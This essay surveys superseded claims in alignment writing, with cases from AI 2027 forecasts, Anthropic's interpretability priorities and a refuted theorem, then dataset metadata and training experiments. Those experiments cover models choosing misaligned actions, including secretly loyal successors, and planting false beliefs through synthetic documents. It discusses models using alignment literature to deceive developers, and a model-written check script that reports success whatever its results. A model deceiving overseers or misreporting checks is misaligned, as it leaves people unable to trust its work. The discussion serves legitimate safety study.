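# Superseded claims in corpora used to train AI alignment research assistants

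## Alignment writing as training data, and what makes a claim superseded

AI alignment is research on making AI systems act as people intend, including systems more capable than today's. The AI company Anthropic describes the goal on its team page, *Alignment*, as ensuring that future models "remain helpful, honest, and harmless".

Most writing on AI alignment is free to read. Researchers publish papers, but they also argue on company blogs and on two linked discussion sites, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. They change their minds in public, sometimes within weeks, and the older text often stays online with no note that the author's view has changed. Language models are trained on this writing, so a model may confidently repeat a view that the author gave up a year ago.

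The harm from such a mistake depends on what the model is for. An alignment research assistant is an AI system that finds, summarises, judges or proposes alignment research for a human. If it recommends a method based on an outdated result, the human has a chance to notice. An automated researcher is an AI agent that chooses, runs and writes up research with little human direction. It may spend a month on experiments that rely on the outdated result and then publish a paper that repeats it, and that paper can end up in the next model's training data.

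### How the writing reaches a model

Text about alignment can enter a model's training data at several stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection, mostly web pages. A forum post is one of a vast number of documents in that collection, and it appears as it was on the day a crawler copied it. Midtraining continues the same prediction task on a smaller, selected collection, where a developer might give research papers or alignment posts more weight. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers, and those answers reflect the views their writers held at the time.

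Retrieval, unlike training, doesn't change the model. Software fetches documents when a user asks a question, and the model reads them before it answers. A fetched page can keep its date and comments if the software preserves them, whereas training combines many documents in the model's weights and leaves no reliable record of what the model learned from which document. Retrieval can therefore supply a correction posted the same day, but it can also supply the old post if that matches the question better.

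### What counts as superseded

A superseded claim is one that its author or later evidence has replaced, corrected or withdrawn, though the text stating it still circulates. The definition applies to claims rather than whole documents, because a single document often contains both superseded claims and claims that still hold. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published a forecast of the coming years in August 2021. According to *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the forecast got many things wrong but correctly predicted chatbots that reason step by step, sweeping export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million, all more than a year before ChatGPT. A rule that treated everything from 2021 as unreliable would reject those correct predictions along with the errors.

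Retraction is a narrower, more formal process in which a publisher or author issues a notice telling readers to stop relying on a published work. *Retracted*, in the newsletter misaligned bits, describes a recent case in which Springer Nature withdrew an influential 2025 study nearly a year after publication because of discrepancies in its pooled statistics. The study had claimed that ChatGPT helps students learn. The retraction applies to the whole paper and doesn't replace its claim with a newer one. ChatGPT may still help students learn, but the study no longer counts as evidence that it does. The Retraction Watch database contains more than 64,000 retractions. A forum post has no publisher to issue a notice, so much of alignment's informal literature lies outside this system.

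Disputed claims are harder to separate out, and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, has many of them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that several influential interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. This is a serious objection to the methods, but it doesn't by itself overturn any particular finding made with them, so a good assistant would report the finding together with the objection.

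A researcher can also come to dispute a claim they once accepted. Many researchers believe in superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same ones to represent unrelated concepts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata now argues that the field misread the classic evidence for this, which he says "convinced much of the field, including me". He was among the first to study InceptionV1, the image model that supplied some of that evidence, and he reports that ordinary improvements in design make 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. His own earlier view is superseded, but the general claim isn't, at least not yet, and he calls his essay a working hypothesis. Authors can settle what they themselves forecast or intend, but only evidence can supersede a claim about how neural networks work.

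Finally, a research group may abandon a priority. Any statement that the group is pursuing it then becomes outdated, but the results of that work remain as valid as before.

### A forecast that moved away and came back

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of the arrival of superhuman AI, on April 3, 2025. Many readers took the title as a prediction. On November 22, 2025, the authors added a note near the top of the page to explain that 2027 had been their most likely year for artificial general intelligence at the time of publication, and that their medians were somewhat later. They also linked to newer forecasts.

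The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder" forward from late 2029 to mid 2028. The Automated Coder milestone is reached when an AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines.

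A much bigger revision followed less than three months later, on November 10. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that they all now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Before the revision, even Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest of the group, had given only a 50% chance of it happening before 2029.

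The biggest reason Lifland and colleagues changed their minds was an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. They calculate that this amounts to a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Their most aggressive forecast from August gave a less than 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They say their model was wrong and have not settled why.

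The August forecast is clearly superseded, since the same people replaced it and said so. The 2025 scenario is harder to classify. Someone who stopped reading in early 2026, when the group's own dates were well beyond 2027, would now be further from its current view than someone who had read only the scenario's original title. The milestones also differ, so a model that combines the Automated Coder dates with the Superhuman AI Researcher dates will attribute to the group a forecast that none of its members made.

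Part of the correction is in a note on the same page as the claim, which is about the best place for it. But any copy of *AI 2027* from its first seven months lacks the note. The note also links to forecasts from January 2026, which the group has since replaced. The current view is in a separate post on a different site.

### A research programme that changed direction

For years Anthropic's interpretability team aimed to explain completely how neural networks work by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, compared the goal to an extremely precise MRI scan "that would fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model" and wrote that recent breakthroughs had convinced him the field was on the right track.

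On December 3, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had moved most of its attention to work likely to affect AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that developers have relied on reading models' written reasoning, and newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Another is a series of incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real targets, in which investigators needed to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

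These are reasons for spending researchers' time differently. They don't refute any circuit or feature that the team described in earlier papers. An assistant can therefore err by still describing the complete account as the team's main project, or by saying that Anthropic has shown such an account to be impossible. The second error sounds better informed and is probably harder to catch.

A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Smith and colleagues, 2025) described the Google DeepMind team's own pivot away from ambitious reverse-engineering. Anthropic's correction is in a later post, by a different author and on a different site from Amodei's essay. Lindsey dates the shift to "the past year", so the team's practice changed before this announcement. Anthropic does mention an "evolving approach" on the team's own page, in a couple of general sentences.

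### A theorem with a counterexample

The third case is mathematical, and here the old claim is simply false. It belongs to the theory of natural latents, which concerns the hidden variables that different minds would arrive at when they summarise the same data. On August 21, 2025, johnswentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, considered two observations, X₁ and X₂, each of which carries nearly all the information that the pair carries about a hidden variable Λ. They measured "nearly" with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

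D(P‖Q) = Σ P ln(P/Q),

which is zero when the distributions P and Q are the same. They then replaced Λ with a new variable Λ′, drawn using X₂ alone. By construction X₂ carries everything the pair does about Λ′. The theorem said that X₁ does nearly as well: if both original errors were at most ε, the new error would be at most 9ε.

The proof first mixed Λ with an uninformative constant, which scales every error down by the same factor, so it seemed that only tiny errors needed checking. For those, the proof replaced the divergence with twice a squared Euclidean distance. Three steps of length √(ε/2) make a path of length 3√(ε/2), and twice the square of that is 9ε.

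In October, two other researchers, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood, found a case in which the new error was more than ten times the larger of the old ones. The swap is valid only where the ratio Q/P is close to one. Scaling P and Q down together makes the errors small but leaves their ratio unchanged. In further counterexamples the error ratio grew without bound, so replacing 9 with a larger number would not fix the theorem. The authors checked, agreed, and put the chance that the flaw was fatal to "a pretty big chunk of our theory" above 80%.

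All of that happened in the comments. In a later copy of *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, the body of the post still presents a proof, and the refutation appears only below it. An earlier copy has no refutation. It has two comments, and in one of them Gillen says that the first part of the proof "feels like magic" and makes him "kinda suspicious", but that everything else makes sense to him.

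Lorell (2025) published a proper correction on October 31 in a new post, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*. He begins by saying that Gillen and Harwood had shown the earlier result to be wrong. He then proves a different version, using a divergence that compares each distribution with the average of the two. Under this measure, each error of the new variable is at most five times the sum of the original errors. One reader had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write code to search for counterexamples, and it found none. This is an example of a research assistant judging a claim, but the check is not entirely reassuring. The reader says he did not read the code, and the first script ends by printing that all examples verify the theorem, whatever the earlier checks returned.

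*(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, a more prominent post, had by then relied on the faulty step. A copy on the mirror site GreaterWrong opens with the statement that after four months of work "we have a proof". The authors later added an edit to the top of the Alignment Forum post, where they admitted that one step was invalid and that they could not repair it, and announced that a year on they had a new proof. Their claim to have a proof was therefore false for about a year, until they found a different one.

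### How the correction gets lost

A model can be trained on any of these claims without its correction. The crawler may have copied the page before the correction was added. The same post may exist on several sites, and a developer who removes duplicates may happen to keep an uncorrected copy. Software that extracts a web page's main text may discard the comments, which in the third case contain the refutation. A correction in a later post is a separate document, and because training normally shuffles documents, it may appear long before or long after the error, with nothing to connect the two.

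A rebuttal link is a recorded connection from a document or claim to a later text that disputes or corrects it. Without one, temporal metadata, which records when a text was written, published, revised or replaced, would at least show which text came first. Provenance metadata records where a text came from, including its author, site, version and review status, and would help to tell an early copy from an edited one. Developers can also put labels of this kind next to each document during training, a practice known as metadata conditioning, in the hope that the model learns to use them. All of this depends on someone having recorded the information, and datasets of alignment writing vary in what they keep.

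Some publishers make superseded claims easy to identify. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* archives the company's former safety goals. One entry gives the goal as worded on February 19, 2026, its target date, its completion on October 6 and its removal from the current list on October 19. A copy of that page therefore includes both the old goal and what happened to it. None of the three cases above has such a clear record.

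If the newer text did get into the training data, one can test whether the model knows the newer view by asking what the AI Futures Project forecast in November 2026. A second test is whether the model gives that view in answer to an undated question, one that names no year and so calls for the current answer, such as when the group expects a superhuman AI researcher. A model can pass the first test and fail the second, and researchers have measured that gap for other kinds of fact. People who use a research assistant mostly ask undated questions.

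## What alignment research datasets record about their documents

In June 2022 a small team released a public dataset of alignment writing along with a study of it, *Researching Alignment Research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022). Volunteers later took over the code, and other projects have reused the documents. Companies that train large models can collect their own data instead. But the people who built these datasets knew the field well, so if they didn't record which claims authors had withdrawn, a general web crawler is unlikely to have done so.

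### The 2022 collection

Kirchner and colleagues gathered forum posts, papers, newsletters, books and transcripts of talks, and scraped the posts on March 21 and June 4, 2022. The text totaled about 89 million tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. They could treat everything on the Alignment Forum as relevant, but relevant papers were harder to identify on the preprint server arXiv, because alignment is a tiny part of what researchers post there.

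They began with a bibliography from early 2020 and added papers from other reading lists or on their own judgement, for a total of 707. When they plotted their arXiv papers by year, alignment research there seemed to be declining, but they suspected that their list had missed recent work.

To find the missing papers they trained a classifier. SPECTER, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, first turns each paper's title and abstract into a vector x, a list of numbers that comes out similar for papers on similar subjects. Logistic regression then computes a score between 0 and 1,

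p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)).

Training picks the weights w and the constant b so that alignment papers score high and papers they merely cite score low. Given one paper of each kind, the classifier ranked the alignment paper higher about three times in four (an AUC of 0.75). The team ran it over arXiv's artificial intelligence category and kept every paper scoring above 75%, a cutoff they chose after skimming the results. This added 4,621 papers, more than six times the number they had picked by hand, and the decline turned into rapid growth.

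The false decline matters to anyone building a research assistant because a collection that starts from an old reading list will contain the old claims and lack many of the papers that corrected them. Checking records one at a time will not reveal the problem. The classifier helped, but it scored papers only on subject matter, so a paper whose main result has since been overturned can score as well as one whose result has held up.

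The team used the data to build two prototypes, a search engine for alignment literature and a summariser made by fine-tuning GPT-J (an open model with 6 billion parameters) on the dataset. The summariser's output will continue to reflect the field's views as of early 2022. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledged that descriptions of the state of the art may soon become inaccurate.

### What StampyAI's version stores

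StampyAI, the volunteer group behind the question-and-answer site AI Safety Info, maintains the successor, the *AI Alignment Research Dataset*. Its stored description lists 14,271 items from the three main forums, arXiv, YouTube transcripts, a few books and many blogs.

That count is probably a little off, because the description of StampyAI's *alignment-research-dataset* is about three months older than most of the files. The maintainers are supposed to regenerate the description whenever the files change. It gives a download size of 485 megabytes, but the files add up to about 440. Hugging Face, which hosts the dataset, gives its last update as November 16, 2023. In 2026 someone who works on the code called the hosted copy out of date and took most of the blame for the delay.

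So the collection is a three-year-old snapshot that predates every correction described in the previous section. It could include Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast, but not his group's later account of what the forecast got right and wrong. The dataset also draws on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability team publishes, but it stops long before the team changed direction. A model fine-tuned on it today would learn many views that were current in 2023, however the records were labeled.

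Every entry in the *AI Alignment Research Dataset* has a publication date, along with its title, authors, web address and full text. The dataset has 26 fields in all, though many apply only to some sources. Two of them, `modified_at` and `data_last_modified`, hold modification dates. These show that somebody changed a document after publication, but not whether the change corrected punctuation or withdrew the main theorem.

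Forum posts also come with karma (the site's score for a post), tags, and the numbers of votes and comments. High karma shows that readers liked a post, but they may well have voted before anyone found a mistake in it. The comment count doesn't show whether commenters praised the post or refuted it, and the dataset doesn't include the comments themselves.

The dataset's records for papers include some fields that could help identify superseded claims, with extra work. Software could use a paper's DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers assign, to look it up in a database of retractions such as Retraction Watch's. A free-text field for authors' comments could hold a notice of withdrawal, but a program would have to interpret the prose to find it. The bibliography field lists only the titles of cited works. Software could use these titles to find later documents that cite an older one,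 but not to tell whether a later document rebuts it or agrees with it.

No field records whether a document has been retracted, replaced by a newer version, or rebutted. An early version of the dataset included the Alignment Newsletter, which summarised new research each week, and kept the summariser's own view of each item in a field called `opinion`. The later list of fields has no equivalent.

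The maintainers give one warning to people who want to train models on the data, that LessWrong posts have "overweighted content on doom and existential risk". They don't mention outdated claims.

Forum posts and blogs make up about half of the stored data by file size. They have no DOI, so a model or its developer would have to rely almost entirely on the dates and text to tell whether a claim has been superseded.

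### One post on its way to a model

Suppose a researcher posts a proof on LessWrong in March 2023. In April a commenter finds a fatal error, and in June the author adds a note at the top to say that the proof fails.

The scraper is the first program to handle the post. According to the code repository for StampyAI's *AI Alignment Research Dataset*, it goes through a list of items, skips those it has already processed, turns each of the rest into an article and adds the article to a database. The database can accept a modified version of an article it already holds, but only if the scraper processes the post again, which it doesn't do by default. The June note may therefore never reach the database if the scraper first processed the post in March, but it would be included as part of the post's text if that happened in July.

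The dataset covers comments less well. In early versions, the scraper collected them, but O'Connell, in *add loader script*, left them out of what users receive because deeply nested replies don't "play nice with huggingface". By 2026 the scraper wasn't collecting comments, and the contributor who called the hosted copy out of date listed collecting them as a major task still to do. The dataset therefore misses any refutation that exists only in comments, as the refutation of the natural latents theorem did at first, no matter when the scraper visits.

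A script called the loader then opens the files for a user. O'Connell's version keeps only the fields on a fixed list. When two records share an identifier, it keeps the first and discards the second, so the user would see only one of the March and July versions even if the files contained both. This early version kept publication dates, but it kept modification dates only for papers. Forum posts gained theirs later.

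This step could remove papers entirely. The early dataset included a paper's full text only if someone had labelled the paper by hand as alignment research. Papers found by the classifier came without text, and the loader discards records without text. Those papers had corrected the false decline, so anyone who loaded the early dataset probably got a collection that again leaned towards older work. The later list of fields no longer includes the hand-made label, so this may not apply to the current files.

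The date can be lost at the last step, in the user's own code. The instructions for the original dataset, *AI Alignment Research Dataset* (2022), include a short example that reads only the text of each record. According to the instructions, reading other fields requires extra code to handle records that lack them. A developer in a hurry will copy the example and lose the date, even though the scraper and the loader kept it. If the scraper ran in March, the model is trained only on the original proof.

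The complaint about missing dates is therefore only partly right. For this dataset, a line or two of code would be enough to write the date at the top of each document before training. Other researchers have tested whether models make good use of a date placed there.

A model may also be able to guess roughly when a text was written. Kirchner and colleagues mapped their posts and papers using only vectors made from titles and abstracts, and older work lay towards one corner and newer work towards the opposite one. Subjects and vocabulary evidently change enough over time to indicate a document's age. But this works better for a whole literature than for a particular claim. The failed proof and the note that withdrew it, for example, are three months apart and use the same words.

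The post can also reach a model through retrieval. StampyAI runs a chatbot that answers questions about AI safety using documents retrieved from the dataset. Its search index can take in newly modified entries, so the June note could reach users without retraining if the scraper had picked it up. A script also marks posts as invalid and removes them from the index. The only test that StampyAI describes for it is whether a post has the right subject tags, so "invalid" means off topic. The same mechanism could remove a refuted post, but the chatbot then couldn't explain what was wrong with it.

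Comments are fairly easy to keep. In May 2026 a pseudonymous user uploaded *lesswrong 260509*, a crawl of LessWrong with 45,933 posts and 906,338 comments, each comment linked to its post and to the comment it answers. In this dataset the April refutation would appear in the same record as the proof. The dataset also stores the exact time the crawler copied each post, so a user can tell an early copy from a late one.

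The dataset also has a retraction mark, but only for comments. LessWrong lets people retract a comment they no longer stand by, and 10,239 of the comments, or 1.1%, have the mark. Posts have no retraction field, edit history or modification date, though StampyAI's version includes the modification date. The dataset therefore shows that an author retracted a post only if the author said so in the text. Comments can also correct a post, but more than a quarter of the posts have none. The dataset's description, which an AI coding tool wrote, warns that old posts may contain outdated claims.

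### What later projects kept

People who reuse these records tend to keep less information about each document. One dataset in the collection *Self-Fulfilling Model Organisms* takes documents from StampyAI and labels them by how they portray AI. It has six columns: an identifier, the source, the text, a category, a label for "alignment sentiment" and whether the document is a target for filtering. It has no column for the date. For example, one record is an Arbital encyclopedia entry explaining what a mathematical operation is, labeled "Unrelated". The source column shows that the entry came from StampyAI's Arbital file, but a user who wanted to know when it was written would have to find it in that file.

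*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) studies whether discussion of misaligned AI in the training data makes models less aligned, and the labels suit that question. A pessimistic post might have that effect whether or not its author still believes it. Reusing the files to train a research assistant would be a problem, because they no longer include the dates StampyAI stored.

A database from 2026 is much closer to a research assistant. Its creator, a former quantitative trader new to the field, wanted to encode every AI safety paper since 2020 compactly enough for an AI with a particular problem to take them all in and decide which to read. He had Claude search for papers and existing lists of papers, which produced about 350 papers. He then collected the roughly 8,000 papers that cited at least three of those, and Claude read the roughly 3,000 that it confidently classified as AI safety. With later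 additions, the database has close to 4,000 papers.

Claude wrote a summary of each paper and recorded its tags, authors and year, among other things. It also scored the papers for novelty, applicability and how much computing power the work needs, but the database's creator advises against relying heavily on those scores. He mentions no field for whether later work has confirmed or overturned a paper. If the database contains both a well-known result and a later paper showing that the result doesn't replicate, an assistant that reads the summaries will find two entries of about the same length. It must work out for itself that one affects the other, although the year shows which came first.

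A careful paper often includes a page on the conditions under which its result holds, and the summaries, at a few sentences each, will probably omit most of them. If later work shows that the result fails outside those conditions, the summary will be false even though the paper may need no correction.

The method's creator points out that it also favours papers that cite other papers, so blog and forum posts are mostly absent. He has since started to add them, building on StampyAI's code. This would bring in posts where many alignment claims first appear, as well as posts where authors retract them. He was also working on collecting comments. If he succeeds, the database could contain refutations that StampyAI's version lacks, though a person or model would still have to link each one to the claim it refutes.

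### Recording research as it happens

All of these datasets are built from finished documents. A software engineer at Google has proposed recording alignment researchers at work so that future models can learn how they think. He argues that years of thought can go into a ten-page paper, and that a model trained only on the paper learns little about how to do research.

His easiest source to collect is the version history of shared documents. Google Docs already tracks edits line by line, and many alignment researchers draft there. One could train a model to predict, from a half-finished draft, what the author will delete or insert next. He also suggests using messages between colleagues, recordings of meetings, screen recordings, keystrokes, and researchers' narration of their work as they do it. Narration takes the most extra time. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who had recorded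 himself working on a toy problem, estimated that narrating an hour of his normal work would make it take 10–20% longer.

The engineer wanted to teach models research skills and wasn't thinking about outdated claims, but these records would contain details of revisions that the published datasets lack. A version history shows which sentence an author removed, when, and what replaced it. If a colleague's objection in a meeting prompted the change, the recording includes that too. Published documents rarely show this sequence, because most authors who change their minds before publication leave no trace of the earlier view.

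Draft histories are mostly text the author rejected, so they contain far more abandoned claims per page than the forums do. If a developer preserved the order of the edits, a model might learn what it looks like when a researcher gives up an idea. But if the developer's code kept only the text, as the 2022 example does, the model would be trained on every discarded idea as though the author had meant it. A document's history also tends to stop at publication, so a record of the drafts would not have included the refutation of the natural latents theorem.

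The main objection to the proposal is privacy, which its author takes seriously. A central store of private research would be a tempting target for hackers, and one insider could leak a great deal. Some alignment work is sensitive, such as interpretability research that also makes models more capable. A public assistant trained on the recordings might reveal unpublished work to anyone who found the right prompt, or imitate a particular researcher well enough for someone to practice persuading them. Many people would also dislike the idea, and they might feel pressure to agree if their colleagues had.

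He would make participation voluntary, limit who has access, and perhaps let researchers store their own data until they choose to release it. He thinks the danger would be smaller if the only users were automated researchers that couldn't post to the internet and worked for a small group of trusted people. That is plausible, but such limits would keep the best record of how researchers change their minds inside a few organisations, while everyone else would still be training on the finished posts.

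## Experiments that train models on writing about AI alignment

A dataset's records show which labels are missing, but not whether their absence makes a model trained on the text worse. To measure how writing about alignment affects a model, researchers have to train several copies on data that differs only in its writing about AI, then compare them. A few groups did this in 2026 to test whether training on text about badly behaved AI makes a model behave badly, which is a different question from whether training on superseded research makes it give outdated answers.

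### Adding and removing writing about AI

Many texts on the web, from science fiction to technical papers, describe AI systems that lie, seize power or refuse to be shut down. A model that learns to predict such text might learn to associate an "AI assistant" with that behavior. Cameron Tice and colleagues reported the first controlled test of this idea in *Alignment Pretraining*, released in January 2026.

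The experiment used four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. One model got the ordinary text. For another, a blocklist removed documents that discuss AI or that mention intelligent non-human characters such as HAL 9000 in a negative light. This removed 9.3% of the pretraining documents and 7.9% of the midtraining documents, and repeats of the remaining documents filled the gap. The other two models got the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which other language models wrote in the form of research papers, news stories, textbook chapters and film plots. In one set of synthetic documents, AI systems facing high-stakes decisions did the wrong thing, and in the other set they did the right thing.

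The team then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions, which Claude Opus 4.5 had written from AI safety texts. In one, based on a passage in *AI 2027*, the model must design its own successor and can make it either faithful to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the model's own values. The synthetic documents covered the 2,671 scenarios drawn from articles, blog posts and podcasts. The team wrote no documents for the other 1,503, which came from a textbook, to test whether an effect extended beyond the situations in the documents.

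The models chose the misaligned action this often before any further training:

| Training text | Article scenarios | Textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The result for the filtered model is the most relevant here because it concerns text that people really wrote. Removing that text made a clear difference, but the blocklist was so broad that nobody can tell how much of the difference came from removing alignment research and how much from removing text about killer-robot films.

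The synthetic documents matched the test questions more closely than ordinary text would, with about 2,800 documents of each kind for every article scenario. Adding documents that showed AI misbehaviour did not change results on the textbook scenarios. Documents that showed good behaviour did improve those results, but stories with kind AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful AI companion, had a much weaker effect. Tice and colleagues think the main documents' close match to the test questions may be the biggest reason they worked better than the stories. Each condition also had only one training run, which took about 20,000 H100 hours, so some of the smaller differences could be noise.

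### What later training undoes

After pretraining, developers fine-tune a model to follow instructions and behave well, which can strengthen or erase what it learned earlier. Tice's team fine-tuned all four models in the same way. With a prompt that asked for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on the good examples. The model trained on extra stories of misbehaviour now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. The team suggests that the stories may have made misbehaviour easier to train away.

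OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reused the same synthetic documents in March 2026 on a model the size of its o4-mini. OpenAI trained one copy on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI, another on the same number about misbehaving AI, and a third on neither. It then trained all three to reason, mostly on mathematics and code. On the original scenarios, the copies still ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller. On most of the chat tests, the two copies trained on the documents scored about the same, and at least as well as the third. On tests where the model acts as an agent, the three were indistinguishable. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have worked by making alignment a more prominent topic, regardless of how the AI in them behaved.

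The most thorough study of what survives is *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, September 2026). The team invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. The clerk can follow a charter, which gives each voyage to a qualified crew that has had little work lately, or it can pick the cheapest crew. Because the world is fictional, the models had no earlier opinions about it. The team midtrained some models on documents about clerks who follow the charter and others on documents about clerks who save money. They varied model size from 12 billion to 110 billion parameters and the amount of midtraining from 1 million to 1 billion tokens.

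The researchers fine-tuned each model on 8,192 worked examples in which the charter and the price pointed to the same crew, so the examples didn't show which one to follow. They then tested the models on cases where the charter and the price pointed to different crews. The largest model followed the charter 90% of the time if it had read about the charter in midtraining, and picked the cheapest crew 92% of the time if it had read about saving money.

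This effect was fragile. Replacing 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with ones that favoured the cheap crew over the charter reduced charter-following from 90% to 13%. Those 164 examples contained fewer than 100,000 tokens, compared with 190 million tokens of midtraining. The same kind of replacement in the other direction reduced the choice of the cheapest crew from 92% to 46%. The problem persisted with larger models and more midtraining.

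Models also often failed to follow rules that appeared in their midtraining documents but not in their fine-tuning examples. The charter has seven clauses, and in one experiment the fine-tuning examples used only five of them. The largest model followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a copy whose training did not include the charter. For a 27-billion-parameter model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gain shrank further when Baines and colleagues replaced the midtraining documents that showed clerks applying those two clauses with documents that only described them.

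Reinforcement learning also weakened the effect of midtraining. In one model, midtraining raised charter-following by 34% after ordinary fine-tuning but by only 8% after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model wrote out its reasoning, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still chose the cheap crew.

In conversation, the model given the 164 contrary examples could still explain the charter and claimed to prefer rules to profit about as often as before, but it didn't act on that stated preference.

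These results come mostly from single runs in one fairly simple game, and the team expects AI companies to have better methods than the public ones it copied. Still, the study used far larger models than *Alignment Pretraining* and tried to break the effect. I expect its warnings about fragility to apply more widely than its exact percentages.

### From behaviour to research judgement

None of these studies measured whether a model's research views were out of date. Someone who wants to use them as evidence about research assistants needs an argument along these lines:

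1. Writing about AI in the training data changes how a model behaves.
2. It also changes which research claims the model accepts.
3. Those changes survive the rest of training.
4. Where the data contain both an old claim and its correction, the old claim often wins.
5. So a research assistant trained on alignment writing will often rely on superseded claims.

The experiments support the claim about behaviour, at least on tests that resemble the training text, but they provide almost no evidence about research claims. The scenario about designing a successor works just as well now that the AI Futures Project has revised its dates several times, because the aligned choice doesn't depend on when superhuman AI arrives. Choosing well doesn't require up-to-date knowledge or follow from it, so a model could choose well in all 4,174 scenarios and still recommend a theorem that has a counterexample.

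In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) give better evidence that models absorb false claims. They wrote detailed descriptions of worlds in which some false statement is true, had a language model turn each description into 40,000 documents, and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on these documents and ordinary web text. A model trained on the false statement that cakes bake at 450°F would use that temperature when asked to write code for a smart oven. The model usually kept defending a false statement when told to think from first principles or when another model argued against it, unless the statement contradicted basic knowledge, such as the law of gravity.

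An outdated result in alignment research is usually plausible, so it resembles the planted claims that models came to believe. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, the false belief typically appeared after training on somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and few alignment claims appear in that many. But most of the planted statements had to replace something the model already knew. A model has probably never read anything else about how errors grow when someone resamples a natural latent, so a handful of documents might be enough to make it believe an outdated claim about that. I don't know of any measurement that settles this.

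The trading-voyage experiment complicates the claim about survival because the model's behavior did not match its knowledge. A research assistant with the same mismatch might correctly explain, when asked, that a theorem had failed, and then draft a research plan that depends on it. Testing the assistant only with questions would not reveal this problem.

The claim that old text outweighs its correction has the least evidence behind it. No experiment described so far put both into the training data and checked which one the model's answers followed. The closest is the experiment that followed midtraining with 164 contrary examples, which easily overrode the larger set of midtraining documents. Corrections are also smaller and later than the writing they correct, but they may not have the same effect. The 164 examples had exactly the same form as the test, which may matter more than the order,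 whereas a forum comment that refutes a proof looks nothing like a user's request for a research plan.

Baines and colleagues also midtrained models on documents about "Python 4", a made-up successor to the programming language in which every line ends with two semicolons and a statement can be true, false or "Perhaps". They then fine-tuned the models on examples that used four of the new rules and left out four others. The models got better at the rules in the examples but got worse at the omitted rules at every size tested. If research corrections work similarly, teaching an assistant about a few famous mistakes won't teach it to apply the other corrections it has read, and may make it less likely to.

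So the argument as it stands doesn't establish its conclusion. The conclusion is still a reasonable guess, mostly because of the work on planted facts, but the behaviour studies alone give little reason to believe it.

### Leaving alignment research out

If writing about AI can do harm, a developer could leave it out of the training data. Beren Millidge argued for this in *The case for removing AI alignment and ML from the training dataset* (2023), but for a different reason. He worried that a model could use the information to deceive its developers. To do so, it would need to know that it is an AI in training, how training works, what the developers watch for, and how they try to read its internal workings. The alignment and machine-learning literature explains nearly all of this, and a model would struggle to work it out from unrelated text.

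He would therefore remove LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and machine-learning papers on arXiv, which he guesses would eliminate about 80% of the relevant material. He expects that removing the forums would reduce general ability very little, because they are a tiny part of a training set. He is less sure about the papers.

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) used a classifier to remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. This cut the model's accuracy on a test of dangerous knowledge by 33% relative to chance performance and left its useful abilities intact. Nobody has shown the same for filtering out alignment research, which shares much of its vocabulary with ordinary machine learning. *Alignment Pretraining* tested its filtered model on seven capability benchmarks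 and found little change, but none of them was designed to test knowledge of alignment.

One objection is that a research assistant has to know the field. In 2023 this concern was largely about future systems. By August 2026, Anthropic had reported that AI agents working as automated researchers had developed training methods to reduce failures such as deception and flattery, and that these methods outperformed ideas from experienced human researchers. A developer who gave up such agents would lose useful research.

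Filtering training data may also make a model less safe. On a personality test, the filtered model in *Alignment Pretraining* showed more dark traits than the one trained on ordinary text, probably because it had learned little about how an AI system ought to answer, so its choices were closer to random. The researchers think it may work best to include many good examples and selectively remove material such as detailed discussion of how developers monitor a model's reasoning.

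In response to the point about assistants, Millidge suggested that developers could train the base model without alignment research, check that it is safe, and only then fine-tune a copy on the research while monitoring it closely. They would hold back the most sensitive material, such as exact testing procedures, even from that copy.

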